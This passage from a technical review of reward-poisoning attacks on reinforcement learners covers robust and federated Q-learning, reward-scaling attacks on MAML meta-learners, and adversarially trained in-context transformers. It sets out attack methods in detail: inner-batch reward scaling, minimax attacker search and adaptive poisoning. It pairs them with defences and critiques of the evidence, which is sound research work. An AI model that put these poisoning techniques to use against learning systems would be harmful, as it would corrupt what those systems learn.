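The defence makes no assumption about what the attacker wants or tries to minimise, unlike the defence of Banihashem and colleagues against cost-minimal attacks. But it does require other information:

- **The corrupted fraction.** An upper limit on ε is enough, though the guarantee then holds for that limit and not for the true value. If the limit is too low, the attacker can take control of the cut-offs. A learner that assumes ε = 0.001 eventually trims a little over 1% at each end, so an attacker with 2% of the readings can set the upper cut-off itself, and the size of its false readings matters again.
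- **The rarest pair.** The learner uses λ to set its step size, waiting period and threshold. It could estimate λ from its visits, but the theorem doesn't cover a learner that does so.
- **The scale of honest rewards.** The basic version needs limits on their average and standard deviation.

A second version of the algorithm removes the last requirement by replacing the unknown limit with t^p, where t is the number of steps so far. Any positive whole number p works in theory, and Maity and Mitra recommend values between 5 and 10. Even if the true limit is 1,000, t⁵ exceeds it by the fourth step, long before the waiting period ends.

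However, the threshold now grows with time, so the limit that always holds for the Q-values becomes too loose for the usual inequality. Maity and Mitra instead use a 1987 result by Shamir and Spencer for sums whose terms have a loose limit that always holds and a tight one that nearly always holds. The final bound is almost the same as before.

They also cover a learner that follows one continuous path, where each state depends on the last. It uses only every τth record, so that the records it keeps are nearly independent. The spacing τ depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the current state. With a mixing time of 10 steps, a run of a million steps and a failure probability of 1%, the learner keeps one record in 280, or about 3,600. This number of records is far below the waiting period in the earlier example, so the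 guarantee would require a much longer run.

The limit on ε is also lower than the one half stated in the 2026 theorem. The paper increases the trimming to allow for chance variation in the number of false rewards, which puts the cut-offs at least 12ε from each end. They therefore meet by the time ε reaches 1/24, or about 4%.

### Simulations

The 2024 paper is purely theoretical. Maity and Mitra first tested the asynchronous algorithm on an artificial grid world with 25 states, ten actions and γ = 0.7, where average rewards lay between 0 and 10. The attacker subtracted 10,000 from 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the rewards. Over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had large errors, while the robust version came close to Q* and stayed there.

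At 1%, the attack lowers every average reward by 100, so the ordinary learner's Q-values end up too low by 100/0.3, or about 333, in the limit, although no true value exceeds about 33. Because the attack lowers all values equally, it doesn't change which action is best in the limit. The test therefore measures the accuracy of the values but is a weak test of whether the defence preserves the right policy. The researchers obtained similar results in larger worlds, with up to 100 states and 50 actions. The robust learner also remained stable when there was no attacker but the honest rewards were heavy-tailed, a condition that seriously disturbed the ordinary learner.

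Three further tests used attacks that do change the policy, in standard small environments from the Gymnasium collection:

| Environment | Honest reward under attack | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 grid | 1 for reaching the goal | Down to −10⁹ |
| CliffWalking | −100 for stepping off the cliff | Up to 10⁵ |
| Taxi | 20 for delivering the passenger | Down to −10⁶ |

The attacker falsified 10%, 20% or 30% of these rewards and no others. In CliffWalking, replacing the reward for 10% of falls with 10⁵ raises the average reward for a fall from −100 to 9,910. A learner that keeps jumping off the cliff then appears to do very well during training, so Maity and Mitra tested the learned policies with the true rewards, where the best route takes 13 steps and scores −13. They report that ordinary Q-learning made significant errors in all three environments and that the robust versions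 did much better.

These runs fall outside the theory in two ways. In FrozenLake, the learner chose most of its actions from its own estimates instead of following a fixed policy. At a corrupted fraction of 10% or more, the trimming rule as printed would place the cut-offs outside the list, so the experiments must have trimmed less than the theorem requires. The results are encouraging evidence for the general method, but they don't test the theorem.

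### When some learners in a group are dishonest

The remaining error can disappear if only a minority of learners are corrupted. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, study federated Q-learning, in which N agents explore separate copies of the same environment and send summaries to a central server. Here ε is the share of dishonest agents, which know everything about the problem and the other agents' data and can send the server any numbers.

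In each round of training, the server sends its current Q-table to all agents. Each honest agent collects a batch of experience without updating the table. For each state-action pair, the agent averages the reward plus the discounted value of the next state over all its visits to that pair. The server then takes a trimmed mean of the agents' averages for each pair and moves the corresponding table entry towards it.

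In most federated methods, agents update their own tables several times between messages. The tables then drift apart even if every agent is honest, which makes false messages harder to detect. When honest agents instead average over a large batch using the same table, their messages are close together, and a false message is trimmed unless it is close to them too.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the final error has two main terms, both multiplied by R/(1 − γ)^(5/2), where R bounds the rewards:

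1 / √(λNT) and ε / √(λT).

T is now the number of steps per agent. Suppose 5 of 100 agents are dishonest and each agent takes 10,000 steps. If we leave out the factors common to both terms and include a factor of √log(1/ε) in the second, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0009. Quadrupling the steps per agent would halve both terms, while quadrupling the number of agents, with the same share dishonest, would halve only the first. The method also needs only on the order of log(NT)/(1 − γ) rounds of communication.

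The second term is again unavoidable, and the proof again uses two different problems that the attacker can make look identical. Both have one state and one action, with normally distributed rewards that differ slightly in their average. An honest agent's T rewards determine that average only to within about R/√T. If the two averages differ by a fraction ε of this distance, the honest agents' data are so similar in the two problems that the attacker can make the overall distributions identical by changing the reports of the roughly ε fraction of agents it controls. The server then has an error on the order of εR/[(1 − γ)√T] in one of the problems with probability at least one quarter, even if it sees all the raw rewards.

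Maity and Mitra extend the method to agents that each explore only part of the environment. The method then requires that at most a fraction ε of the agents that visit each state-action pair be dishonest. If only one agent visits a pair and that agent is dishonest, the server can't learn the pair's value.

The error vanishes only if the honest agents' rewards are all true. If an attacker replaces 1% of B's rewards with 100 for every agent, every agent's average for B approaches 1.792. The server then receives nearly identical reports, so it has no outliers to trim.

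### Small changes to every reward

None of these algorithms defends against an attacker who changes every reward a little. The smallest attack on recorded data in the two-action world corrupts every reward in this way. The trimmed mean and the median both return the false values, 0.89 for A and 0.91 for B, so the learner chooses B. The robust learner does resist an attack that sets 1% of B's rewards to 100, although that attack changes B's average about nine times as much as the smallest attack does.

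A small corrupted fraction overall is not enough either if the attacker can concentrate the corruption on one action. If an attacker always reports 0.7 for A to a learner whose regret is at most √T, it falsifies at most 1% of all rewards over a million steps. But these include every reward for A, so the trimmed mean of A's history is 0.7.

Maity and Mitra's asynchronous model excludes this attack because the rewards the attacker can corrupt are chosen at random, so each action has about the same corrupted fraction. Their fixed data-gathering policy would also force the attacker to falsify more rewards. If the learner tries A in half of all steps regardless of its estimates, the attacker has to falsify half of all rewards.

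## Corrupting rewards during gradient-based meta-learning

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't harm a Q-learner in the long run. If the attacker halves both rewards in the two-action world, the Q-values fall from 10 and 9.8 to 5 and 4.9, and the learner still chooses A. The same change can harm a meta-learner that looks for a meta-policy, a starting policy from which it can adapt to each new task. A meta-learner may take only one or two learning steps in each task, so the length of those steps matters, and that length depends on the scale of the rewards.

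Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who exploits this. (This is a different paper from the one by Li, Zhang and Wu, who attacked a learner in a maze.) They argue that the optimality results for earlier reward attacks don't apply to meta-learning, because those results are for learners that rely on value estimates, which a false reward affects more directly. Their own results use a much weaker notion of optimality.

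### Adaptation by gradient steps

The learner's policy here is a neural network whose parameters θ determine the probability of each action. The policy's expected return in task i is J_i(θ). A policy-gradient method raises this return without computing Q-values. The learner runs the policy for a batch of episodes, and for each action it took, it shifts θ to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. The average of these shifts, g_i, estimates the gradient of J_i, the direction in which the return rises fastest.

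Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, uses gradients at two levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The learner draws several tasks at random.
2. In each task, it runs the meta-policy θ for an inner batch of episodes and takes one gradient step, which gives the adapted policy θ + αg_i.
3. It runs each adapted policy for an outer batch of episodes.
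4. It moves θ in the direction that would have raised the adapted policies' average return.

The learner therefore maximises L(θ), the average over tasks of the expected value of J_i(θ + αg_i). A meta-policy can score badly in every task before adaptation and still be the best, if a single update produces policies that score well.

The fourth step is difficult because changing θ also changes which episodes end up in the inner batch. Fallah, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the original method omits this effect, which biases its updates. They add the missing term and prove that the corrected algorithm, SG-MRL, finds an approximate stationary point of L, where the expected length of the gradient is at most a tolerance ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ sampled gradients. The proof assumes bounded,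 non-negative rewards and a policy whose probabilities change smoothly with θ.

Li and colleagues attack the SG-MRL algorithm. Even without an attacker, its guarantee is only local, so the learner may end up with a meta-policy far worse than the best one.

### Attacks on the inner and outer batches

The attacker multiplies every reward in a batch by a number κ (δ in the paper) from an allowed range. It tries to make the meta-policy perform as badly as possible after training, when the learner adapts to new tasks with true rewards.

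In an inner attack, the attacker multiplies only the rewards in the inner batches by κ. The gradient estimate is proportional to the rewards, so the adapted policy becomes θ + ακg_i. A κ of 0.5 halves the step, 0 removes it, and a negative κ reverses it. The outer rewards are still true, so the learner correctly measures how well its policies perform after the falsified step and finds the best starting parameters for that step.

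In an outer attack, the attacker multiplies the rewards by κ in the outer batches only, so the learner maximises κL(θ). Any positive κ leaves the best start unchanged. With κ = −1, the learner searches for the start with the lowest L, which is the most any attack can achieve. Li and colleagues call this case trivial and focus on the other two.

A combined attack applies the same κ to both batches, and the problem is difficult only because of this constraint. An attacker who could choose a separate κ for each batch would leave the inner rewards alone and reverse the outer ones. The inner attack is therefore more interesting, because it shows what an attacker can do without changing the rewards that measure success.

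### How the step length moves the best start

A small example shows how an inner attack works. Suppose that θ is a single number and the learner wants to minimise the losses of two tasks, each of the form ½h(θ − c)², where h is the curvature. The first task has h = 1 and c = 0, and the second has h = 4 and c = 1, so the second task's loss rises more steeply on either side of its optimum.

With a step size of 0.2, one gradient step multiplies the distance from a task's optimum by 1 − 0.2h, which is 0.8 in the first task and 0.2 in the second. The total loss after adaptation is

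½ [0.64θ² + 0.16(θ − 1)²],

which is smallest at θ = 0.2, where it equals 0.064. One step nearly solves the steep task from anywhere nearby, so the best start lies close to the optimum of the flat one.

If the attacker sets κ = 0.5, the step is half as long and the two factors are 0.9 and 0.6. The learner now minimises ½ [0.81θ² + 1.44(θ − 1)²] and settles on θ = 0.64. When it later adapts with uncorrupted steps of 0.2, its total loss is 0.141, more than twice the loss without the attack, even though the attack hasn't moved the optimum of either task.

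| κ | Learned start | Total loss during training | Total loss after honest adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 1 (no attack) | 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.98 | 0.224 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.259 | 0.141 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.208 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.260 |

*Online Meta-Learning* (2019) gives the general solution for quadratic losses, which weights each task according to its curvature. According to *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020), MAML in effect gives more weight to tasks that are hard for gradient descent, such as the flat one here. Lowering κ towards zero removes this extra weight. At κ = 0 the learner does not adapt during training and minimises the sum of the original losses.

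If all tasks have the same curvature, κ does not affect the final meta-policy. *When Does Adaptation Win?* (2026) proves that the best starting point is then the average of the tasks' optima for any step size that is not too large. An attacker who halved or doubled a small step would change how fast the learner adapts during training, but the learner would still end up with the same meta-policy.

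Distorting the inner step during training can even improve test performance. Bernacchia (2021), in *Meta-learning with negative learning rates*, derives the test loss of one-step MAML for linear regression with noisy data. When the model has more parameters than there are data points in the outer batches, the best inner step size during training is always negative, although the best step size for adapting to a new task is positive. In one of the paper's examples, multiplying a training step of 0.2 by −5 lowers the test loss given by the formula from about 0.72 to about 0.68. With many tasks and fewer parameters than data points, the training step has little effect on test loss.

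*Negative Inner-Loop Learning Rates Learn Universal Features* (2022) reports a similar effect in neural networks. When each parameter had its own learned inner step size, most of the step sizes became negative. None of these results concerns reinforcement learning, but they show that an attacker can't assume a small or negative κ is harmful.

The learner can also defend against positive values of κ simply by dividing the returns in each batch by their standard deviation, which cancels the factor. A negative κ still reverses the step. Li and colleagues report no test of this defence.

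### A leader-follower problem and its substitute

Write F(κ, θ) for the average return after an inner step scaled by κ, so that L(θ) = F(1, θ), and write θ*(κ) for the start that maximises F(κ, θ). The attacker's problem in an inner attack is to

minimise L(θ*(κ)) over the allowed values of κ.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first as the leader and the learner follows with its best response. Li and colleagues assume that training always leads to one particular best response, which avoids ambiguity when several starting points are equally good.

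The attacker can't easily solve this problem during training. To evaluate L, it would have to see how the meta-policy performs after an honest step, but the learner under attack takes only falsified steps. Li and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a minimax problem:

minimise over κ the maximum over θ of F(κ, θ).

The attacker now tries to lower the learner's performance during training, which it can estimate from the learner's own episodes.

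The two problems can have very different solutions. Suppose κ can lie anywhere between 0 and 5 in the example with two tasks. The minimax attacker chooses κ = 0, which gives the highest training loss and leads to a loss of 0.208 after honest adaptation. The most harmful choice is κ = 5, which raises that loss to 0.32. At κ = 5, the inner step takes the flat task to its optimum, so the learner can start at the optimum of the steep task and reach zero training loss, which would make this attack seem the least harmful to an attacker who looked only at training performance.

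Proposition 1 in the paper connects the two problems. It states that

L(θ*(κ)) ≤ F(κ, θ*(κ)) + C|κ − 1|,

where C depends on the step size and on an upper limit on the length of the policy gradient. An honest and a falsified step from the same start end at most a fixed multiple of |κ − 1| apart, and the return can change only so fast between those two points. Li and colleagues conclude that if training performance gets worse, performance after training can't be any better.

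The penalty term makes the bound too weak to support this conclusion. Since θ*(κ) is the best start for κ, F(κ, θ*(κ)) is at least F(κ, θ*(1)). The argument that proves the proposition also shows that F(κ, θ*(1)) is at least L(θ*(1)) − C|κ − 1|. The right-hand side of the bound adds the penalty back, so it is never below L(θ*(1)), the performance of a learner that isn't under attack. So with the constant from the proof, the bound implies only that an attacked learner does no better than the best unattacked one, which is true by definition.

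The informal conclusion fails when the tasks have equal curvature. The attacker can then lower training performance by shortening the inner step, but the learner still finds the best meta-policy.

### The intermittent and persistent schemes

The attacker searches for a good κ by estimating how F changes with it. For each task, this slope is α times the inner product of g_i with the gradient of the return at the adapted policy. If the two point in similar directions, a longer step would have helped the learner, so the attacker lowers κ. If they point in opposite directions, the step has gone too far, so the attacker raises κ. In the two-task example, a longer step would help at first, so the attacker lowers κ from 1 to the edge of the allowed range.

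Li and colleagues propose two schedules for this search:

- **Intermittent attack.** The attacker holds κ constant until the learner's policy has stabilised, changes κ by one small step, and waits again.
- **Persistent attack.** The attacker changes κ after every update of the meta-policy, but by smaller steps than the learner takes, so that the learner has nearly adjusted to each value before it changes much.

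(In the printed pseudocode for the intermittent attack, the step in κ has a plus sign, which would help the learner. The text and the proof use the opposite direction.)

Both attacks are adaptive because the choice of κ depends on the current policy. The attacker sees the learner's episodes and its policy network but not the simulator or the rest of the learning process. Li and colleagues call this a black-box attack, though their attacker has considerably more information than Xu and colleagues' attacker, who never sees the policy. The formula for the slope applies only if the learner adapts by a gradient step.

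Li and colleagues say the persistent attack is less stealthy because it manipulates rewards in every round. But once the intermittent attacker has moved κ away from 1, it also falsifies every inner reward in every round, and only its changes to κ are intermittent. The inner and outer batches were the same size in the experiments, so an inner attack falsifies about half of all training rewards, and a combined attack falsifies all of them.

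### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems guarantee that some round of training, not necessarily the last, reaches an approximate stationary point of the minimax problem within on the order of 1/ε² updates of κ. At such a point, neither side can expect to gain more than ε by changing its own variable by a distance of up to 1, judging by the slope of F there. Li and colleagues call an attack "optimal" if it meets this condition.

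| | Intermittent attack | Persistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of κ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Learner updates per update of κ | log(1/ε) | 1 |
| Batch size | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Condition on the learner's problem | Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Restricted secant inequality |

The entries for updates and batch size leave out constant factors. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many updates in both schemes. The batches must also grow, so the total number of episodes rises by a factor of about 16 for the persistent attack and more than 64 for the intermittent one. All experiments used batches of 20 episodes.

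Several assumptions are standard: the policy gradient is bounded, the slopes of F change smoothly, the sampled gradients are correct on average with limited variance, and κ lies in a bounded interval. The last row of the table contains the strong ones. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is

½ ‖∇F‖² ≥ m [max F − F],

where the gradient and the maximum are over θ and m is a positive constant. It means that the learner can't get stuck at a start that is worse than the best one. The restricted secant inequality is stronger. It requires that

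∇F · (θ*(κ) − θ) ≥ m ‖θ*(κ) − θ‖²,

so the gradient always points at least partly towards the optimum, and its length grows with the distance.

Both conditions are weaker than the strong convexity that many similar proofs assume. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when meta-learning satisfies either one, but they include plots from their training runs in which the inequalities held, one of them up to a constant.

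Neither condition can hold for all values of θ when rewards are bounded. Under the second, F would have to fall without limit as θ moves away from the optimum, but bounded rewards over an episode of fixed length can't add up to an unlimited loss. Under the first, the shortfall would have to grow exponentially forever if θ started anywhere but an optimum and kept moving in the direction that lowers F fastest. Both conditions can hold in a limited region around the optimum, but the theorems then need the additional assumption that training stays in that region.

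Even when these conditions hold, they don't guarantee that the attack is globally optimal. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition makes the learner's side of a stationary point nearly optimal, because a small gradient then implies a small shortfall. The guarantee for the attacker is still only local. If there is only one task and gradients are exact, the learner starts at that task's optimum, where the inner gradient is zero and F doesn't depend on κ. Every κ, including κ = 1, then counts as an optimal attack, even though none does harm.

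The guarantee is also for the minimax problem without the penalty term |κ − 1|, whereas the experiments included it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stationarity is a local property, and that they can't compare a stationary point with the global optimum or calculate how much damage it does. For recorded rewards, by contrast, the attacker's problem is convex, so an attacker can find the exact optimum.

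### Results on two simulated tasks

In the 2D navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal drawn at random from a unit square. At each of up to 100 steps, its reward is minus the squared distance to the goal. In the half-cheetah task, a simulated two-legged robot has to run at a target speed drawn at random between 0 and 2. At each of 200 steps, its reward is minus the difference between its speed and the target.

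Li and colleagues trained each meta-policy for 1,000 rounds and then tested it with honest adaptation. They did this for learners that take one or two inner gradient steps. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Task | Inner steps | Attack | Score, no attack | Score, intermittent | Score, persistent | Final κ, intermittent | Final κ, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 1 | Inner | −10.92 | −30.06 | −298.77 | −0.24 | −39.56 |
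| 2D navigation | 1 | Combined | −10.92 | −155.84 | −488.97 | −12.96 | −38.58 |
| 2D navigation | 2 | Inner | −6.41 | −33.75 | −362.07 | 2.78 | −2.36 |
| 2D navigation | 2 | Combined | −6.41 | −141.45 | −151.20 | −0.29 | −2.60 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | Inner | −63.41 | −129.25 | −101.13 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | Combined | −63.41 | −98.92 | −93.65 | −5.94 | 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | Inner | −61.86 | −91.92 | −127.17 | 5.81 | 0.06 |
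| Half-cheetah | 2 | Combined | −61.86 | −94.11 | −104.53 | 4.23 | 0.66 |

If rewards are added up without discounting, as in the paper's definition of the return, an agent that stays in the centre of the square scores about −16.7 on average. The attacked navigation agents did worse than this. A score of −298.77 means an average squared distance of about 3 over a full episode. No two points in the square have a squared distance above 2, so the agent must have spent much of its time outside it. By the same measure, a robot that always runs at a speed of 1, whatever its target speed, scores about −100, which is roughly what the attacked robots scored.

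Li and colleagues note that the two schemes don't generally produce the same κ or the same corrupted meta-policy. Against the two-step navigation learner, for example, the intermittent inner attack ended with κ = 2.78, which lengthens the inner steps, while the persistent one ended with κ = −2.36, which reverses them. Such differences are expected from a local search, but they also mean that at least one of the two attacks is usually not the best available.

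### How small was the attack?

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that an attacker can significantly reduce performance with minor effort. Their main illustration for half-cheetah is an attack with κ = 0.967, which changes each reward by only about 3%. Their main illustration for navigation has κ = −12.96, which they describe in one place as the result of an inner attack and in another as the result of a combined attack. The persistent inner attack on the one-step navigation learner ended with κ = −39.56, which turns a reward of −0.25 into almost 10. That is a large change, and an operator who knew that rewards can't be positive would notice it at once.

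The half-cheetah results are harder to explain. In the persistent inner attack, κ ended at 0.98, and the score fell from −63.41 to −101.13. Such a small change in κ should do little damage, because the unattacked start is already at the maximum of L, and a small shift away from a smooth maximum barely lowers L. In the example with two tasks, κ = 0.98 raises the loss by less than half a percent.

There are several possible explanations. κ may have been further from 1 earlier in training, a small disturbance may have led the neural network to a different local optimum, or separate training runs may differ this much by chance. The reported standard deviations can't rule out chance, because they come from testing a single meta-policy with ten random seeds and so measure variation between tests, not between training runs. Separating these explanations would require repeating the training many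 times, both without an attack and with κ held at 0.98.

A comparison with Fallah and colleagues is another reason for caution about the half-cheetah results. Their meta-policy, which used a different network and training settings, scored −91.73 after one step without any attack. The two unattacked scores differ by about 28 points, while three of the four one-step attacks lowered the score by 30 to 38. In navigation, the unattacked scores were −16.90 and −10.92, and the attacks did far more damage than this difference, so the evidence for their effect is stronger there.

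Li and colleagues also compare the learner's apparent progress under attack with its actual progress. They measure both by the reinforce loss, their name for the quantity that the policy-gradient step tries to raise. In some runs, this loss rose during the attack as if the learner were improving, once even above its level without an attack. When measured with uncorrupted inner steps, it stayed at a modest level or fell. A learner that monitors only the reinforce loss could therefore miss the attack. But this loss is only a stand-in for the return, and it isn't clear that an attack that makes training look successful serves the minimax objective.

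### Training the learner to expect an attack

In the persistent attack, the learner takes steps of 0.1 and the attacker takes steps of 0.01. Li and colleagues suggest that a learner should reduce its step size if it suspects an attack. If it moves more slowly than the attacker, the attacker in effect responds to the learner instead of the other way round. The learner then looks for the starting point with the best training performance under the worst κ. They tested this with steps of 0.01 for the learner and 0.1 for the attacker.

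| Task | Inner steps | Inner attack | Combined attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 1 | −11.50 | −11.34 | −10.92 |
| 2D navigation | 2 | −33.67 | −26.26 | −6.41 |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | −63.26 | Failed | −63.41 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | −75.09 | Failed | −61.04 |

With one inner step, the defence restored nearly all of the lost performance in three of the four cases. With two inner steps, the navigation scores were much better than without the defence, but still four or five times as bad as without an attack. The defence failed against combined attacks on half-cheetah. Li and colleagues note that not all the half-cheetah runs produced a meta-policy comparable to the unattacked one, so the successful scores may come from the better runs. They call the method largely a heuristic.

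The experiment also multiplied the attacker's step size by ten while dividing the learner's by ten. A real learner controls only its own step size, and an attacker who noticed the change could take smaller steps too. Without a test that changes only the learner's step size, it is unclear why the defence worked.

Moving second doesn't always hurt an attacker either. Suppose κ can lie between 0 and 1 in the example with two tasks. κ = 0 gives the highest training loss whatever start the learner chooses, so it makes no difference who moves first. The robust learner prepares for κ = 0 and chooses a start of 0.8. The attack would have led an ordinary learner to the same start, and the loss after honest adaptation is again 0.208 instead of 0.064. Li and colleagues recognise that good training performance under attack doesn't guarantee good performance after it.

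### Meta-learners that use off-policy data

MAML is on-policy, meaning it learns from episodes that its current policies generate. The attacker relies on this because it uses the outer batch to estimate how well the adapted policy performs. Li and colleagues expect their schemes to work on other on-policy meta-learners, including those that adapt through a recurrent network's memory. They didn't test this, and the attacker would need a different formula for the effect of κ on a learner without an inner gradient step.

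Off-policy methods learn about one policy from the actions of another. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of acting optimally while taking exploratory actions. Meta-Q-Learning is an off-policy meta-learner that extends value-based learning to many tasks. An attacker who sees only the exploratory episodes may not know how an attack affects the policy the learner is training. One remedy would be to tell the attacker how much more or less likely that policy is than the exploratory policy to take each observed action. Li and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work.

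It isn't clear whether rescaling the rewards would harm a value-based meta-learner. If its Q-values converge in every training task, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant κ multiplies all the Q-values by κ and leaves the best actions unchanged, as in ordinary Q-learning. But a learner that recognises a new task partly by the rewards it receives could be misled when the rewards return to their true scale after training.

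No attack published since 2022 seems to have settled this question. The closest later work, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), concerns false rewards at test time, whereas Li and colleagues attack during training. Xu and colleagues' single-task attacks on off-policy deep learners penalise a fixed set of actions, so they don't need to estimate any gradient. The same approach would avoid the attacker's estimation problem in off-policy meta-learning, but it would have to work across many tasks with different best actions.

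## Corrupting the rewards a trained model sees while adapting to a new task

Li and colleagues' attacker falsifies rewards while a meta-learner trains and stops before the learner adapts to new tasks. An attacker can also wait until adaptation. Meta-learners that use in-context reinforcement learning adapt to a new task with all their weights frozen. They choose each action based on a record of their earlier actions in the task and the rewards that followed. An attacker who falsifies the rewards in that record can mislead such a model even if no one tampered with its training.

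Paulius Sasnauskas, Yiğit Yalın and Goran Radanović study this attack and a defence against it in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025; later version at ICML 2026). They believe they are the first to study reward poisoning in meta-reinforcement learning, though Li and colleagues attacked the training stage in 2022.

### A model that adapts by reading

The victim is a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies large language models. To train a DPT, the researchers repeat three steps many times:

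1. They draw a task at random and collect a record of states, actions and rewards in it, for example by acting at random.
2. They draw one more state and look up the best action there, which they can do because they know the training tasks.
3. They adjust the model so that it gives this action a higher probability when it reads the record and the state.

In a new task, the model starts with an empty record, draws each action from its output probabilities, and reads the growing record as it goes. In one test, it had to find a hidden goal, not used in training, in a 10 × 10 room. Given records of random behaviour that had earned 1.1 on average, it earned 61.5.

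Lee and colleagues prove that a DPT acts like a posterior sampler. A posterior sampler calculates how probable each possible task is given the record, draws one task with those probabilities, and acts as if that task were the true one. In single-state problems, this method is called Thompson sampling. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. For problems with several states, the theorem applies to a slightly modified version of the model.

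Under the same assumption, the trained model doesn't depend on which algorithm gathered its training records, as long as the algorithms can produce the same records and act only on what they have observed. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) notes this in a more general framework. Choosing different actions when gathering the records therefore can't make the model robust, but putting false rewards in them can.

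Suppose B always gives a reward of 0.8, while A is good in half of all tasks, where it gives 1, and bad in the other half, where it gives 0.6. With honest rewards, one try of A reveals which kind of task it is. Suppose an attacker then interferes in 40% of steps, subtracting 1 from A's reward where A is good and adding 1 where it is bad. A's average reward becomes 0.6 in the good case and 1.0 in the bad one, so a learner that compares averages chooses wrongly in both. A model that has seen such corrupted records in training can still recognise the task from one try of A, because rewards of 0 and 1 occur only where A is good, and rewards of 0.6 and 1.6 only where it is bad.

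### The attacker's budget

Sasnauskas and colleagues use the same corruption model as Maity and Mitra's asynchronous version, in which the attacker may replace each reward with probability ε. The attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward, and aims only to make the learner do badly. A non-adaptive attacker adds to the reward a fixed amount for each action, or for each state-action pair in larger problems. An adaptive attacker is a second transformer that reads the learner's past actions and the true rewards.

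The budget B limits the 2-norm of the average changes to the actions' rewards at each corrupted step, not the total over time. With five actions and B = 3, the attacker can change one action's reward by 3 or all five by about 1.34 each. These changes are large in the main test, where true average rewards lie between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.4, subtracting 3 from the best action's reward lowers its average by 1.2, which puts it below every other action.

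The budget is soft. The attacker maximises

−(expected true return) − 10 × max(0, size of the attack − B),

minus a similar penalty if the false rewards vary too much. Exceeding the budget by 1 is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the learner's return by more than 10.

### One learner against many attackers

The learner uses the same weights in every task, and its objective is to maximize the average true return across tasks. Each task has its own attacker. Sasnauskas and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of learner and attackers in which none can improve its own objective by changing alone.

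They approximate it by training both sides together. They start with an ordinary DPT and 200 tasks, and in each round:

1. The learner acts for one episode in every task while that task's attacker corrupts its rewards.
2. Each attacker uses the true rewards to improve its attack by REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method.
3. The learner reads the corrupted records and adjusts its weights to make the best actions more probable.

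In the third step, an oracle that knows the tasks supplies the best actions, so the learner is given the correct actions even though the rewards it sees are false. The researchers freeze the weights after 20 rounds in the simplest test and after up to 400 in others. They call the result an adversarially trained DPT, or AT-DPT.

Needing an oracle is a serious practical constraint. In the simplest test, when the researchers replaced 30% of the oracle's answers with the second-best action, the learner's losses under attack rose by about 70%. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for near-optimal data as a practical obstacle to in-context methods even without an attacker.

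### Results with five actions

The main test is a bandit problem with one state and five actions. The researchers draw each action's average reward uniformly between 0 and 1, and individual rewards vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. They measure regret in true rewards over 500 steps. A learner choosing at random would have a regret of about 167.

They compare AT-DPT with ordinary Thompson sampling, with UCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible average reward, and with a robust version of each. In *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) add a bonus to every estimate to make up for rewards that an attacker may have lowered. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Niss and Tewari (2019) present crUCB, which replaces the average in UCB with a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest rewards for each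 action. The table gives each learner's regret under non-adaptive attacks with B = 3 and ε = 0.4.

| Learner | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Attacker trained against this learner | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 102.9 | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
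| UCB | 104.1 | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| crUCB | 86.0 | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT does far better than the others against trained attackers, but has slightly higher regret than DPT when there is no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned or modified both robust algorithms, which did much worse in their original form. AT-DPT's advantage shrinks when there is less corruption. At ε = 0.1, with attackers trained for 400 rounds, its regret was 14.1, compared with 18.9 for crUCB and 27.8 for Thompson sampling.

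Training against attackers that learn matters. A DPT trained on random attacks instead had a regret of about 40 at ε = 0.4.

The gap is wider in a problem with ten actions whose average rewards depend on only two unknown numbers. At ε = 0.4, AT-DPT had a regret of 2.5, compared with 37.7 for LinUCB, a version of UCB for such problems, and 37.5 for a robust version of LinUCB. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that AT-DPT benefits from knowing which tasks are plausible. An attacker who changes each action's reward separately usually produces rewards that don't fit any values of the two numbers, and a model that has trained on many such tasks can discount them.

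### Larger decision problems

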